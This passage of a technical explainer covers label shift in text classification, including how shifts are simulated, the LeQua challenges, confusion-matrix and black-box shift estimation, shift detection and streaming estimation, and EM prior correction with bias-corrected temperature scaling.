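- **Knock-out shift** removes a fraction of one class from the training and validation sets. With three equally common classes, removing 80% of the negative texts lowers their share from 33% to 9%. Removing all of them would break the rule that every target class must occur in the source.
- **Tweak-one shift** gives one class a chosen share and splits the rest evenly. If 70% of texts are negative, the neutral and positive classes get 15% each.

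### Skewing the training set or the test set

Researchers can skew the training set, the test set or both. Skewing the test set takes less computation, and the results are easier to interpret. The researcher trains each classifier once, saves its probabilities for every test text and reuses them for thousands of resampled test sets. Iqbal and colleagues worked this way, which also let them compare all their systems on the same resampled texts.

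A researcher who skews the training set has to train a new classifier for each skew, and each one has less data. Suppose the training set has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, and the researcher wants 90% to be positive. The largest possible set has all 5,000 positive reviews and 556 negative ones, which discards 44% of the data. If accuracy then falls on a balanced test set, the cause could be the wrong class prior, the smaller training set or the shortage of negative examples.

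Using 5,000 training reviews at every skew keeps the total size constant. But the number of negative reviews still falls from 2,500 in the balanced set to 500 in the skewed one, so the classifier may learn that class poorly. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the class prior should therefore skew the test set. Skewing the training set is better for studying what happens when a team has few examples of a rare class, because the shortage is then part of the problem.

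Balanced training classes also make a simulation an easier test of correction methods. With two equally common training classes, the weight q(y)/p(y) cannot exceed 2. If one class makes up 10% of the training data, its weight can reach 10, and any error in its posterior matters more.

### The LeQua challenges

The LeQua challenges are the best-known shared tests of this kind for text. In them, teams estimate class proportions in samples of Amazon product reviews. Esuli and colleagues organized the first in 2022. They left out reviews that were shorter than 200 characters or that no user had marked as useful. One task had two sentiment classes, and the other had 28 product categories, such as baby and beauty products.

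| | Sentiment | Product category |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 28 |
| Training reviews, at natural proportions | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Development samples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviews in each sample | 250 | 1,000 |

The organizers drew the class proportions for each development and test sample uniformly at random. Teams could work from the raw text or from ready-made numerical vectors.

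LeQua ranked teams by relative absolute error, which is the average over classes of

|estimated share − true share| / true share

Estimating a 2% class share as 4% gives a relative error of 100%, while estimating a 50% share as 52% gives an error of 4%. Small classes therefore dominate the score, which matters most in the category task, where the average share is under 4%. The organizers add a small constant to every share so that the error is defined when a class is absent.

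The second and latest edition was in 2024. LeQua 2024 had four tasks, all with ready-made vectors:

- Three tasks tested label shift, with two classes, with many classes and with ordered classes. *Quantification via Gaussian Latent Space Representations* (2025) describes the many-class task as the same 28 categories with shorter vectors, and the ordered one as estimating the share of each star rating from one to five.
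- The fourth had two classes and tested covariate shift.

LeQua scores only the estimated proportions, so a good result does not show that a method labels individual reviews more accurately. The organizers presented the 2024 edition at a workshop whose successor, QCDS 2026, has broadened to cover classification under changed data as well as quantification.

### How resampling can distort results

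If a target sample needs more texts from a class than the pool contains, the researcher has to draw with replacement, so some texts appear more than once. For example, if a pool has 200 negative reviews and the target needs 1,800, each review appears nine times on average, and a single misclassified review counts as about nine errors. Moreo and colleagues call such samples clearly undesirable. In their protocol for texts with several labels, they draw without replacement and skip any proportion for which the pool is too small, so they cannot test large shifts towards rare classes.

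Drawing with replacement duplicates texts even if the class proportions stay the same. A sample of 1,000 texts drawn this way from a pool of 1,000 leaves out about 37% of the pool and repeats other texts.

These duplicates can make calibration look worse than it is. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average of absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 20 texts a confidence of 80%, it might by chance get 70% or 90% of them right. Both results count as a gap of 10 points, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. A sample with many duplicates behaves like a smaller sample, so its chance gaps are larger.

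To measure how much resampling itself distorts results, Iqbal and colleagues resampled test sets without changing the class proportions. This raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.05 to 1.4 points. In the same study, changing the proportions with alpha at 1 mostly raised ECE by less than 1.5 points, so the distortion could be about as large as the effect they wanted to measure. To remove it, they resampled each test set once with shifted proportions and once with its original ones, and took the difference in ECE. Plain error rates don't need this control, because chance errors in both directions cancel out on average.

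**Merged classes.** Researchers often turn star ratings into two sentiment classes. LeQua 2022 counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive. This is safe if they merge the ratings first and then draw at random within each merged class, as LeQua did. If they draw proportions for the five ratings and merge afterwards, the mix within each class changes. For the negative class,

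p(x|negative) = p(1 star|negative) p(x|1 star) + p(2 stars|negative) p(x|2 stars)

so p(x|negative) generally changes when the share of one-star reviews among the negative ones does, even if the texts at each rating stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of one-star reviews and 60% of two-star reviews. If half of the negative reviews have one star, its recall for the negative class is 75%. If 80% of them do, its recall is 84%. A correction that assumes fixed recall would then be wrong.

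Merging one-star and two-star reviews into one class before changing the class proportions keeps the mix within that class the same. This isolates the effect of label shift but may make the experiment less realistic. A faulty batch of a product would probably bring in more one-star reviews without a matching rise in two-star ones.

Enlarging a class with altered copies of its examples can also change p(x|y). In an experiment on eye scans, Shrikumar and colleagues simulated label shift by adding flipped and rotated copies of diseased scans but not of healthy ones. The calibration set included such copies of both, so healthy scans appeared in fewer orientations in the target set than in the calibration set. Paraphrasing texts from only one class would carry the same risk.

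Even a careful simulation can mislead if it covers only a few sets of class proportions, or target priors. Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model they had fine-tuned on each task. They measured how much more expected calibration error (ECE) rose under label shift for Jev than for DeBERTa. This difference varied widely across target priors, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points on financial sentiment and 7.4 points on hate speech.

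Before running their main tests, the researchers fixed a set of 50 target priors with alpha at 1. On financial sentiment, ECE rose by 1.7 points more for Jev than for DeBERTa on this set, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.5. When they later averaged over 2,000 priors, the difference was 0.4 points, well below that interval. The interval included uncertainty from the limited number of test texts but not from the choice of the 50 priors. On hate speech, the fixed set favored Jev by 0.8 points, while five other sets of 50 favored DeBERTa by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and the difference averaged zero over 2,000 priors.

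Such swings are expected with 50 priors. Given those standard deviations, the standard error of the average is about 0.8 points for financial sentiment and 1.0 for hate speech. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 2,900 priors for financial sentiment and 5,500 for hate speech. This takes little computation when the classifier's probabilities are already saved, since each extra prior only requires another draw.

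### The dispute over realism

Critics of the artificial-prevalence protocol object that many of its class proportions would rarely occur in practice. For tweets about a politician, for example, the protocol gives samples with no negative tweets as much weight as samples in which half are negative. The alternative is the natural-prevalence protocol, which leaves the class proportions of a dataset's original training and test sets unchanged.

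Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) raise two objections to the natural protocol in *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*. The first is that it gives too few tests. A method that estimates class proportions gives one estimate per test set, so testing it on 11 datasets is like testing a classifier on 11 documents. When they repeated an earlier comparison on 11 tweet datasets, using artificial class proportions, they reached very different conclusions about which methods worked best.

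Their second objection is that natural test sets usually contain little shift, because they tend to come from the same source as the training data. A method that ignores the test texts and returns the training proportions can then do well, and might even beat every serious method. In the SemEval 2016 tweet data, for example, the three class shares are 15.7%, 35.1% and 49.2% in training and 16.3%, 34.1% and 49.7% in the test set, according to figures published by their institute, ISTI-CNR. Returning the training shares would give an average error of only 0.7 percentage points.

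Even a large dataset may contain little label shift. Moreo and Sebastiani cite an earlier experiment that divided a year of news stories into 52 weeks and estimated the share of each of 99 topics in each week. This gave 5,148 natural tests, but most had very little shift.

Moreo and Sebastiani argue that artificial proportions are the fairest choice when nothing is known about how the real ones will change, because the protocol then makes no assumption that favors a particular method. The point about natural test sets is convincing, but giving equal weight to all proportions is also an assumption. If 90% of the training reviews are positive and the target's positive share is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, the two shares differ by 41 points on average. A method could rank first in such a test because it handles large shifts well, and still be a poor choice for a company whose proportions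 move by 5 points a year.

Reporting results separately for small and large shifts would let such a company find the results that apply to it. Draws centred on the source prior also help if the researcher chooses alpha to match the changes expected in practice. An organization with good records can do better by resampling its labelled messages to match past class proportions. If the bank knows its share of complaints for each week of the past year, it can use those 52 shares, including the one from the week after the outage.

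## Estimating the new class proportions from a classifier's error rates

A company seldom knows the target class proportions that the reweighting formula requires, but it usually has plenty of unlabelled target texts. It can run the classifier on these texts and count the predictions for each class. These counts are generally wrong, but under label shift the company can correct them using the classifier's error rates.

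### Why counting predicted labels misleads

The classifier in the sentiment example, trained on reviews that were 90% positive, labels 98.2% of positive reviews and 53.9% of negative reviews positive. On a target with equal numbers of each, it therefore labels 76.1% of reviews positive, and a company that trusted the count would overstate the positive share by 26 points. For any target,

predicted share = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true share

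which here is 53.9% plus 0.443 times the true share. A 10-point change in the true share moves the count by only 4.4 points, so the count understates how far the target has moved from the training proportions. If every review were negative, the classifier would still label 54% of them positive.

The bank's router has a milder version of the same problem. Before the outage, it flagged 12.5% of messages as complaints when the true share was 10%. Afterwards, it flagged 35% when the true share was 40%.

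Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels still gives a biased estimate. In the sentiment example, the average probability of a positive review is 90% on the source, which is correct because the classifier is calibrated there. On the balanced target, the average is 73.6% instead of 50%, because each probability still includes the source class prior. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. If it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, they suspect that the true rate is even higher.

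### Inverting the confusion matrix

Write ŷ for the predicted class. The share of target texts that receive a given label is a sum over the true classes:

q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) q(y)

Under label shift, the rates q(ŷ|y) are the same as in the source, so the company can replace them with p(ŷ|y), which it can measure on labelled source texts:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

It gets the left-hand side by counting predicted labels in the target, so only the true shares q(y) are unknown. There is one equation for each class. In matrix form, the predicted shares equal the confusion matrix, with one column of rates per true class, times the true shares. Multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the matrix gives the true ones. With two classes this reduces to

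true share = (predicted share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the sentiment example, that is (0.761 − 0.539) / (0.982 − 0.539), or 50%. For the bank after the outage, it is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 40%.

The company should measure the error rates on a validation set, because a classifier usually makes fewer errors on its training texts. The validation texts must come from the source but can have different class proportions, since the error rates within each class don't depend on those proportions.

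Epidemiologists used this correction long before machine-learning researchers did. Lipton and colleagues trace it to a 1966 article by Buck, Gart and others on comparing a screening test with a reference test. They learned of the earlier work only after submitting their own paper. George Forman developed the correction for quantification in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005) and *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008). *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) uses Forman's name for it, "adjusted classify and count".

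This correction's record is mixed. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) cites two papers that report good results and two that report unsatisfactory ones, including Forman's from 2008. Most of these experiments created label shift deliberately, so a violation of the label shift assumption cannot explain the failures. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) tested the correction on networks of linked items instead of plain text. With an ordinary neural network as the classifier, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated shares on all five datasets. The largest improvement was from 8.3 to 4.8 percentage points and the smallest was from 3.6 to 3.4.

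### How much noise the correction adds

In a sample of 1,000 target reviews, the predicted-positive share has a standard error of 1.35 points. The formula divides this share by 0.443, which raises the standard error of the estimate to about 3 points. Labelling the 1,000 reviews by hand would give a standard error of 1.6 points. If the error rates are known exactly, the classifier's labels on 1,000 reviews estimate the positive share about as precisely as 270 hand labels.

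In practice the error rates are estimates too. If a validation set of 1,000 reviews has the source proportions, only 100 are negative, so the false-positive rate has a standard error of 5 points, which adds more noise than the target sample does. The total standard error of the estimated proportion is 6.4 points, and even unlimited target reviews would reduce it only to about 5.7. Labelling 500 validation reviews from each class instead would reduce it to 4.0 points with the same amount of labelling. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers from each class when nothing is known about the target.

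Moving the threshold from −1.10 to 0 would raise the difference between recall and the false-positive rate to 0.683 and reduce the standard error from 1,000 target reviews from 3.0 to 2.3 points. A team can use one threshold for estimating proportions and another for labelling texts.

Noise can also produce impossible estimates. If 2% of the target reviews were positive, the estimate at the original threshold would be negative in about 29% of samples of 1,000 reviews. Teams usually replace negative estimates with zero, which makes the average estimate slightly too high.

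### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extended the approach to modern classifiers in 2018 under the name black-box shift estimation. They use the joint form of the confusion matrix, whose entries are shares of all source texts. The unknowns are then the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) that the reweighting formula needs:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y)

The method treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its predictions, so the classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the confusion matrix has an inverse. An overconfident sentiment classifier can yield good estimates of the class proportions, though the company would still have to recalibrate it before reweighting its posteriors. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each training example by the estimated weight of its class. They set negative weights to zero, because a negative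 weight would train the classifier to misclassify examples of that class.

Their main theoretical result is a limit on the error of the estimated weights ŵ. With n validation examples from the source, m unlabelled target examples and k classes, it holds with high probability that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

The left-hand side is the sum of squared errors in the weights, and C is a constant. The first term in the second bracket is the error from estimating the confusion matrix, and it grows with the size of the shift. The second is the error from counting predicted labels in the target. More unlabelled text reduces only the second term.

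The factor σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is close to zero when two very different sets of class proportions would produce almost the same predicted labels. Halving σ quadruples the limit, so offsetting the change takes about four times as much data. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the rarest class's share of the source data, so even a perfect classifier has a small σ if some class is rare there.

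The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a sample size. The theorem applies only when n is greater than 80 log n / σ². For the sentiment classifier and its 90% positive source, σ is 0.045, so the theorem would require about 520,000 validation reviews. The direct calculation above shows that far fewer give a usable estimate.

Lipton and colleagues tested black-box shift estimation only on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They compared it with a method that matches the distribution of the images, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. Black-box shift estimation handled larger datasets and gave more accurate weights as the data grew. It did worse than the other method on very small datasets, partly because it used only half of the labelled data to train the classifier and the other half to estimate the confusion matrix.

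### When the matrix is nearly singular

Suppose the bank wants to know how many messages report lost cards and how many report stolen ones. Customers describe both in similar words, so the router labels 52% of lost-card messages "lost", but also 48% of stolen-card messages. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, 0.04, so a one-point error in the predicted share becomes a 25-point error in the estimate. With 1,000 such messages, half of each kind, the standard error would be about 40 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

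A rare class can cause a similar failure. If fraud reports make up 0.1% of the training messages, the router may never assign fraud the highest probability. The confusion matrix row for "predicted fraud" is then all zeros, so the matrix has no inverse.

One remedy is to merge the classes that the classifier confuses. The bank could accurately estimate the combined share of lost and stolen cards, even though it could not separate them. Another is to use the pseudo-inverse, which always exists but in these cases gives only one of many sets of weights that fit the counts equally well. The algorithm from Lipton and colleagues makes no correction when σ is below a chosen minimum. They also suggest using σ to choose between classifiers, since a team can calculate it from labelled source data alone.

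**Using probabilities instead of labels.** Even if a classifier never predicts a class, it can still give that class a higher probability on the class's own texts than on others. The "soft" version of the method uses this information by replacing each rate in the confusion matrix with the average probability that the classifier gives a class, and the predicted-label counts with average probabilities over the target. In the sentiment example, the average probability of "positive" is 94.1% for positive reviews, 53.0% for negative ones and 73.6% on the balanced target. The two-class formula gives (0.736 − 0.530) / (0.941 − 0.530), which is again 50%.

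With 1,000 target reviews, the soft version also has a smaller standard error here, 2.4 points instead of 3.0, because a review just above the threshold no longer counts as much as an obviously enthusiastic one.

Lipton and colleagues write that the soft matrix has an inverse if each class gets its highest average probability on its own texts. This is true for two or three classes but not always for four or more. With four, for example, an even mixture of the first two classes can produce the same average probabilities as an even mixture of the other two. A team with four or more classes should therefore check σ directly.

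### Pulling the estimate towards no shift

With little data, weights computed from the exact inverse of the confusion matrix may fit the noise in that matrix. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* that the estimated matrix can come arbitrarily close to having no inverse, which makes the weights arbitrarily bad. Their method favors weights close to 1, which means no shift.

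The first step chooses weights that minimise

‖Ĉw − q̂‖ + Δ‖w − 1‖

where Ĉ is the estimated confusion matrix and q̂ the list of predicted-label shares in the target. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the counts, and the second how far they are from 1. The penalty Δ is larger when the confusion matrix is more uncertain. The researchers penalise the distance itself and not its square, because squaring would shrink large shifts too much.

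The second step moves each weight a fraction λ of the way from 1 to its estimate. Suppose the first step has found the correct weights for the balanced target in the sentiment example, 0.56 for positive reviews and 5 for negative ones. With λ at one half, the weights become 0.78 and 3, which correspond to a target that is 70% positive, halfway between the source share of 90% and the estimate of 50%. Reweighting with this figure would recover 10 of the 12 available accuracy points, as with the earlier rough guess of 70%. Shrinking therefore loses little accuracy here when the estimate is correct, and it can prevent a serious loss when the estimate is bad.

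Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove an error bound that is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of k, the number of classes, and requires no minimum sample size. They ran experiments on the same two image collections as Lipton and colleagues. When there were few target images, partial correction improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and no correction. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for cases where label shift holds only approximately, uses the Azizzadenesheli estimator by default.

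The advantage did not carry over to a harder test. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) compared both methods on 100 classes of images, with training sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. When the rarest class was about a fifth as common as the most common one, the plain method gave better estimates, and accuracy after correction was 66% to 68%, against 63% for the regularised method. When the rarest class was about a fiftieth as common, the plain method became erratic. Its accuracy ranged from 41% to 51% across five levels of variation in the target proportions, while the regularised method's stayed at about 44%. Perhaps the penalty kept the estimates too close to the training proportions. A team with many classes should compare both methods on simulated shifts of its own data before relying on either.

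### Detecting a shift from predicted labels

A correction can make a classifier worse if the class proportions have not changed, because the estimated weights will differ from 1 by chance. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest testing for a shift first and correcting only if the test finds one. If the label shift assumption holds and the confusion matrix has an inverse, the predicted-label shares differ between source and target exactly when the true shares do, so a team can test for a shift by comparing source and target predictions with a standard statistical test.

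The chi-squared test suits this purpose. For each class, it squares the difference between the observed and expected number of predictions and divides by the expected number, then adds up the results. In 50 messages, the bank would expect 6.25 complaint labels before the outage and an average of 17.5 after it. These counts give a statistic of 23, far above 3.84, the value it would exceed only 5% of the time if the proportions had not changed. If complaints rose only from 10% to 15% of messages, the bank would need about 600 messages for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

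To test how well label shift can be detected, Lipton and colleagues removed some images of the digit 5 from the source data. When half of the 5s were gone, comparing predicted labels detected the shift more often than comparing the images themselves. Detection improved as the classifier became more accurate.

In October 2026, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to text in *SHIFT-JEV*, which monitors language models that choose from a list of options. They ran it on two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 from a changed source. To change the class proportions, they resampled news stories so that some topics were 10 or 100 times as common as others. One detector ran a chi-squared test on the predicted labels in a window of 50 items. The others checked for changes in the model's confidence, its estimated risk of error or its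 internal representation of each text.

| What the detector monitors | Changed class proportions detected | New subject matter detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | 95% / 99% | 97% / 94% | 6% / 10% |
| Highest probability | 0% / 0% | 98% / 97% | 2% / 5% |
| Distance from familiar texts | 0% / 0% | 97% / 98% | 6% / 5% |
| Estimated risk of error | 0% / 0% | 99% / 97% | 7% / 3% |

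The label test detected the changed proportions after about 36 items on average. When only half of the later items came from the changed source, it still detected the change in 80% of cases for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. The other detectors missed the change because each news story looked familiar and the model's confidence had not changed.

These detection rates probably overstate how well the test finds pure label shift. The ordinary items came from four tasks, including sentiment analysis and science questions, but the changed ones were all news stories. Dropping the other three tasks would change the predicted labels even if the news topics kept their usual proportions. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. The larger model's 10% is five streams out of 50, so its excess over the 5% target could easily be chance.

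The label test responds to new subject matter as well as to changed class proportions, so an alarm alone does not identify the kind of shift. Running a detector for unfamiliar texts alongside it helps distinguish the two. If only the label test raises an alarm, changed class proportions are a likely cause, though Saeed and colleagues found that rewording or reordering the options could also trigger it.

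Comparing estimates from several classifiers is another way to check the label shift assumption. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* notes that under label shift the estimates should all agree, apart from sampling noise. The company could even compare estimates from two thresholds of its sentiment classifier. If one threshold gives 50% positive and the other 65%, with standard errors of 3 points, the texts within the classes have probably changed.

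After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV leaves more of the uncertain items unanswered instead of estimating the new proportions. For the larger model and the most skewed news stories, this reduced the share of streams in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong from 20% to zero, but it also reduced the share of items answered from 93.5% to 86.3%.

### Tracking proportions in a stream

The bank's share of complaints may change from hour to hour, so a single estimate soon goes out of date. The simplest approach is to apply the correction to the most recent messages, but the bank must then decide how many to include. Lipton and colleagues note that including more gives a less noisy estimate, but one that reflects older proportions.

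Suppose the positive share in the sentiment example is near 50% and rises by one point every 100 reviews. An estimate from the last 1,000 reviews has a standard error of 3 points but lags 5 points behind the current share. An estimate from the last 100 lags by only half a point, but its standard error is nearly 10 points. A window of about 600 reviews gives the smallest overall error. The best window length depends on how fast the share changes, which the company does not know in advance.

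*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced methods that update after every item without seeing any true labels. They apply the inverse confusion matrix to each prediction separately. In the sentiment example, a review that the classifier labels positive gives an estimated positive share of 104%, and one it labels negative gives −122%. Neither figure is a possible share by itself, but when the classifier labels 76.1% of reviews positive, the average is 50%.

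These single-item estimates can be averaged over the whole history or over a fixed window. They can also be used to estimate the classifier's current error rate, because under label shift that rate is an average of fixed per-class error rates, weighted by the current class proportions. Wu and colleagues use this in a third method, online gradient descent, which adjusts the class weights slightly after each item in the direction that should reduce errors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average error exceeds that of the best fixed correction by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the stream gets longer.

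The experiments tested the methods on images, with class proportions that switched back and forth at regular intervals, and on real text, 233,748 abstracts of computer-science preprints from 1991 to 2020 in 23 subject categories. The abstracts were sorted by date, with the oldest half used to train a simple word-based classifier, the next quarter for validation and the newest quarter for testing. The table shows error rates.

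| Correction | Images, switch every 1,000 items | Images, switch every 10,000 items | Preprint abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Best fixed correction, chosen using the true labels | 10.2% | 10.2% | 25.6% |
| Average over the whole history | 10.3% | 10.3% | 25.6% |
| Last 100 items | 8.9% | 8.5% | 30.1% |
| Last 1,000 items | 11.2% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Last 10,000 items | 10.3% | 10.8% | 25.9% |
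| Online gradient descent | 10.2% | 10.1% | 25.7% |

A window works well on the images when it is much shorter than the interval between switches. It works poorly when it is as long as the interval, because just after each switch the whole window comes from the previous phase. On the abstracts, a window of 100 was worse than no correction, probably because 100 predictions are too few to estimate 23 class proportions.

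Wu and colleagues recommend online gradient descent as the most reliable choice. On the abstracts, a variant that calculates the gradient differently had the lowest error, 25.5%. The best fixed correction came within 0.1 points of that, so nearly all of the gain came from correcting the outdated training proportions once. The experiment is good evidence that the confusion matrix can help with real text, but not that continuous tracking is worth the extra work when subjects change slowly.

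Later work changed how the estimate is updated as new data arrive. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) credits Wu and colleagues with introducing the online label shift problem. According to Hu and Barria, the 2022 paper added a new way to estimate the classifier's error without labels, and a later paper by Baby and others recast the task as online regression.

Hu and Barria's own method, from November 2025, keeps a running estimate of the class proportions without using a confusion matrix. For each new item, it uses the estimate to reweight the classifier's probabilities, then adjusts the estimate towards the result. It also updates the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which represents the information gathered so far about the proportions. One setting controls the size of the adjustments. Larger adjustments make the estimate react faster but leave it less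 accurate.

Hu and Barria tested the method only on images. It needed about 1,500 to 2,000 items to settle with 100 classes, and 10,000 to 11,000 on the much larger ImageNet collection. On ImageNet it was more accurate than black-box shift estimation, at 52.2% compared with 50.9% in the most skewed test. The target proportions stayed fixed within each stream, so the experiments measure how quickly the method learns one new set of proportions, but not how well it follows proportions that keep changing. Hu and Barria also did not compare it with the earlier streaming methods.

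## Estimating the new class proportions by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood finds the class proportions under which the target texts are most probable. It uses the classifier's posterior for every text, so it distinguishes a review with a 51% chance of being positive from one with a 99% chance, whereas correcting a count of predicted labels treats the two the same.

The standard algorithm is EM prior correction, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. EM (expectation maximisation) is a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing, and here the true labels are missing. EM prior correction appears in some papers as SLD, EMQ or MLLS.

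### The algorithm on four texts

If a company knew the target proportions, it could correct the posteriors with the reweighting formula. If it had the corrected posteriors, it could average them to get the proportions. EM prior correction starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Take the source prior as the first estimate of the target prior.
2. Multiply each text's original posterior for each class by the estimated target prior over the source prior, then divide the results by their total.
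3. Average these rescaled posteriors over all the target texts. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the source had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the target contains four reviews whose posterior probabilities of being positive are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first pass leaves these posteriors unchanged because the estimate equals the source prior, and their average is 0.55.

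In the next pass, the weights are 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for positive and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for negative. For the third review, this gives 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the rescaled posterior is 0.44/0.98, or 0.45. The average over the four reviews is now 0.585. In the table, the average of the posteriors in each row becomes the estimate in the next row.

| Estimated positive share | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 |
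|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.585 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Each pass closes about a quarter of the gap between the estimate and its final value of 0.676. By the last pass, the predicted label for the third review has changed from negative to positive.

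Step 2 always starts from the original posteriors. Applying the same weights to the previous pass's results would count the same shift several times.

The estimate also applies only to one batch of texts, so the company has to run the algorithm again for the next batch. A very small batch gives a useless estimate. If the batch contained only the second review, for example, the estimate would rise to 100% positive.

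### The likelihood, and how much four texts reveal

Under label shift, the probability of a text in the target is a mixture of the class distributions, Σ q(y) p(x|y). Nobody knows p(x|y) for whole texts, but Bayes' rule replaces it with p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). The factor p(x) does not depend on the target proportions, so the log-likelihood of the batch is

constant + Σ log [ Σ q(y) p(y|x) / p(y) ]

where the outer sum runs over the texts and the inner one over the classes. The only inputs are the classifier's posteriors and the source prior. (Prompted language models have no known source prior, so they need a substitute.)

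Each pass of EM either raises this likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is also concave, so it has no lower peaks where EM could get stuck. Any standard optimiser for concave functions would therefore work as well as EM.

In the four-review example, the likelihood at the final estimate is only 7% higher than at 50% positive. Even at 100% positive, it is just 25% below its peak. If every share was equally plausible beforehand, a 95% interval for the positive share runs from 7% to 97%.

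Keith and O'Connor (2018) build intervals for document proportions this way in *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence*. They derive an implicit likelihood for each document from an ordinary classifier's posteriors, then calculate how plausible each possible share is for the whole group. Their intervals contained the true share more reliably than those from an alternative method, and were much more robust to changes in the class prior. But such an interval accounts only for the number of texts and how ambiguous they are, so if the posteriors are wrong, it can be narrow and still miss the true share.

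With more texts and correct posteriors, the estimate quickly becomes useful. For the balanced target in the earlier sentiment example, 1,000 reviews give a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 points from correcting the classifier's predicted labels, even with the error rates known exactly. The estimate is now as precise as one from about 550 hand labels, up from 270 with the correction.

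### What miscalibration does to the estimate

The likelihood uses the posteriors in place of the unknown text distributions, so an error in the posteriors becomes an error in the estimate. Take a classifier trained on two equally common classes that is right 84.1% of the time for each, and suppose it states the same confidence for every prediction. On a target that is 80% positive, it labels 70.5% of texts positive. The EM estimate depends on the confidence it states:

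| Stated confidence | Estimated positive share |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100% |
| 84.1% (calibrated) | 80% |
| 95% | 73% |

If the classifier is overconfident, the correction is too small, because the classifier's stated error rate is too low to explain much of the difference between the count and the truth. If it is underconfident, the correction is too large, and here the estimated share of a class that makes up a fifth of the target would fall to zero. The confusion matrix method would give 80% in all three cases, since it uses measured error rates.

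Miscalibration can also make EM estimate a shift where there is none. Suppose the sentiment classifier from the earlier example doubles all its log-odds, and the company runs EM on new reviews that are still 90% positive. With 90% as the source prior, the estimate rises to about 94%. More generally, Alexandari and colleagues prove that on unshifted data, EM stays at the source prior only if that prior equals the classifier's average prediction on the source.

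### Why class offsets matter more than a temperature

Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the classifier before running EM. They combine a single temperature T with an offset b for each class, and call this bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS):

recalibrated p(y|x) ∝ exp( score(y) / T + b(y) )

A team fits T and the offsets on a validation set whose classes are in the source proportions. It chooses the values that minimise the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class.

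Fitting the offsets makes the average prediction for each class equal that class's share of the validation set, because the derivative of the log loss with respect to b(y) is zero only when the two are equal. This removes the kind of error that causes EM to estimate a false shift. A temperature can make all the posteriors more or less extreme, but it cannot lower the probabilities of just one class that the classifier predicts too often.

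Omitting the offsets affects rare classes most, because the weight divides by the source prior. Suppose fraud reports make up 1% of the source data, but the router's predicted probability of fraud averages 2% across all messages. On unshifted data, the first EM estimate for fraud is then 2%, so the next pass doubles the odds of fraud for every message, and the estimate rises again.

Alexandari and colleagues tested EM on scans for diabetic eye disease. In the source, 73% of the scans were healthy, and they made two targets with 50% and 90% healthy scans. With temperature scaling and a source prior counted from the labels, EM lowered accuracy by about 65 points on the first target and 92 on the second. Using the average prediction as the source prior turned these losses into gains of 2 to 3 points. With BCTS, the gains were about 4 points, and the choice of source prior made no difference,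 as the derivative implies.

They also compared EM with the soft version of the regularised confusion matrix method on everyday images. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated class weights under the most severe shifts they tried.

| Recalibration | EM, 10 classes | Confusion matrix, 10 classes | EM, 100 classes | Confusion matrix, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
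| Temperature only | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| BCTS | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

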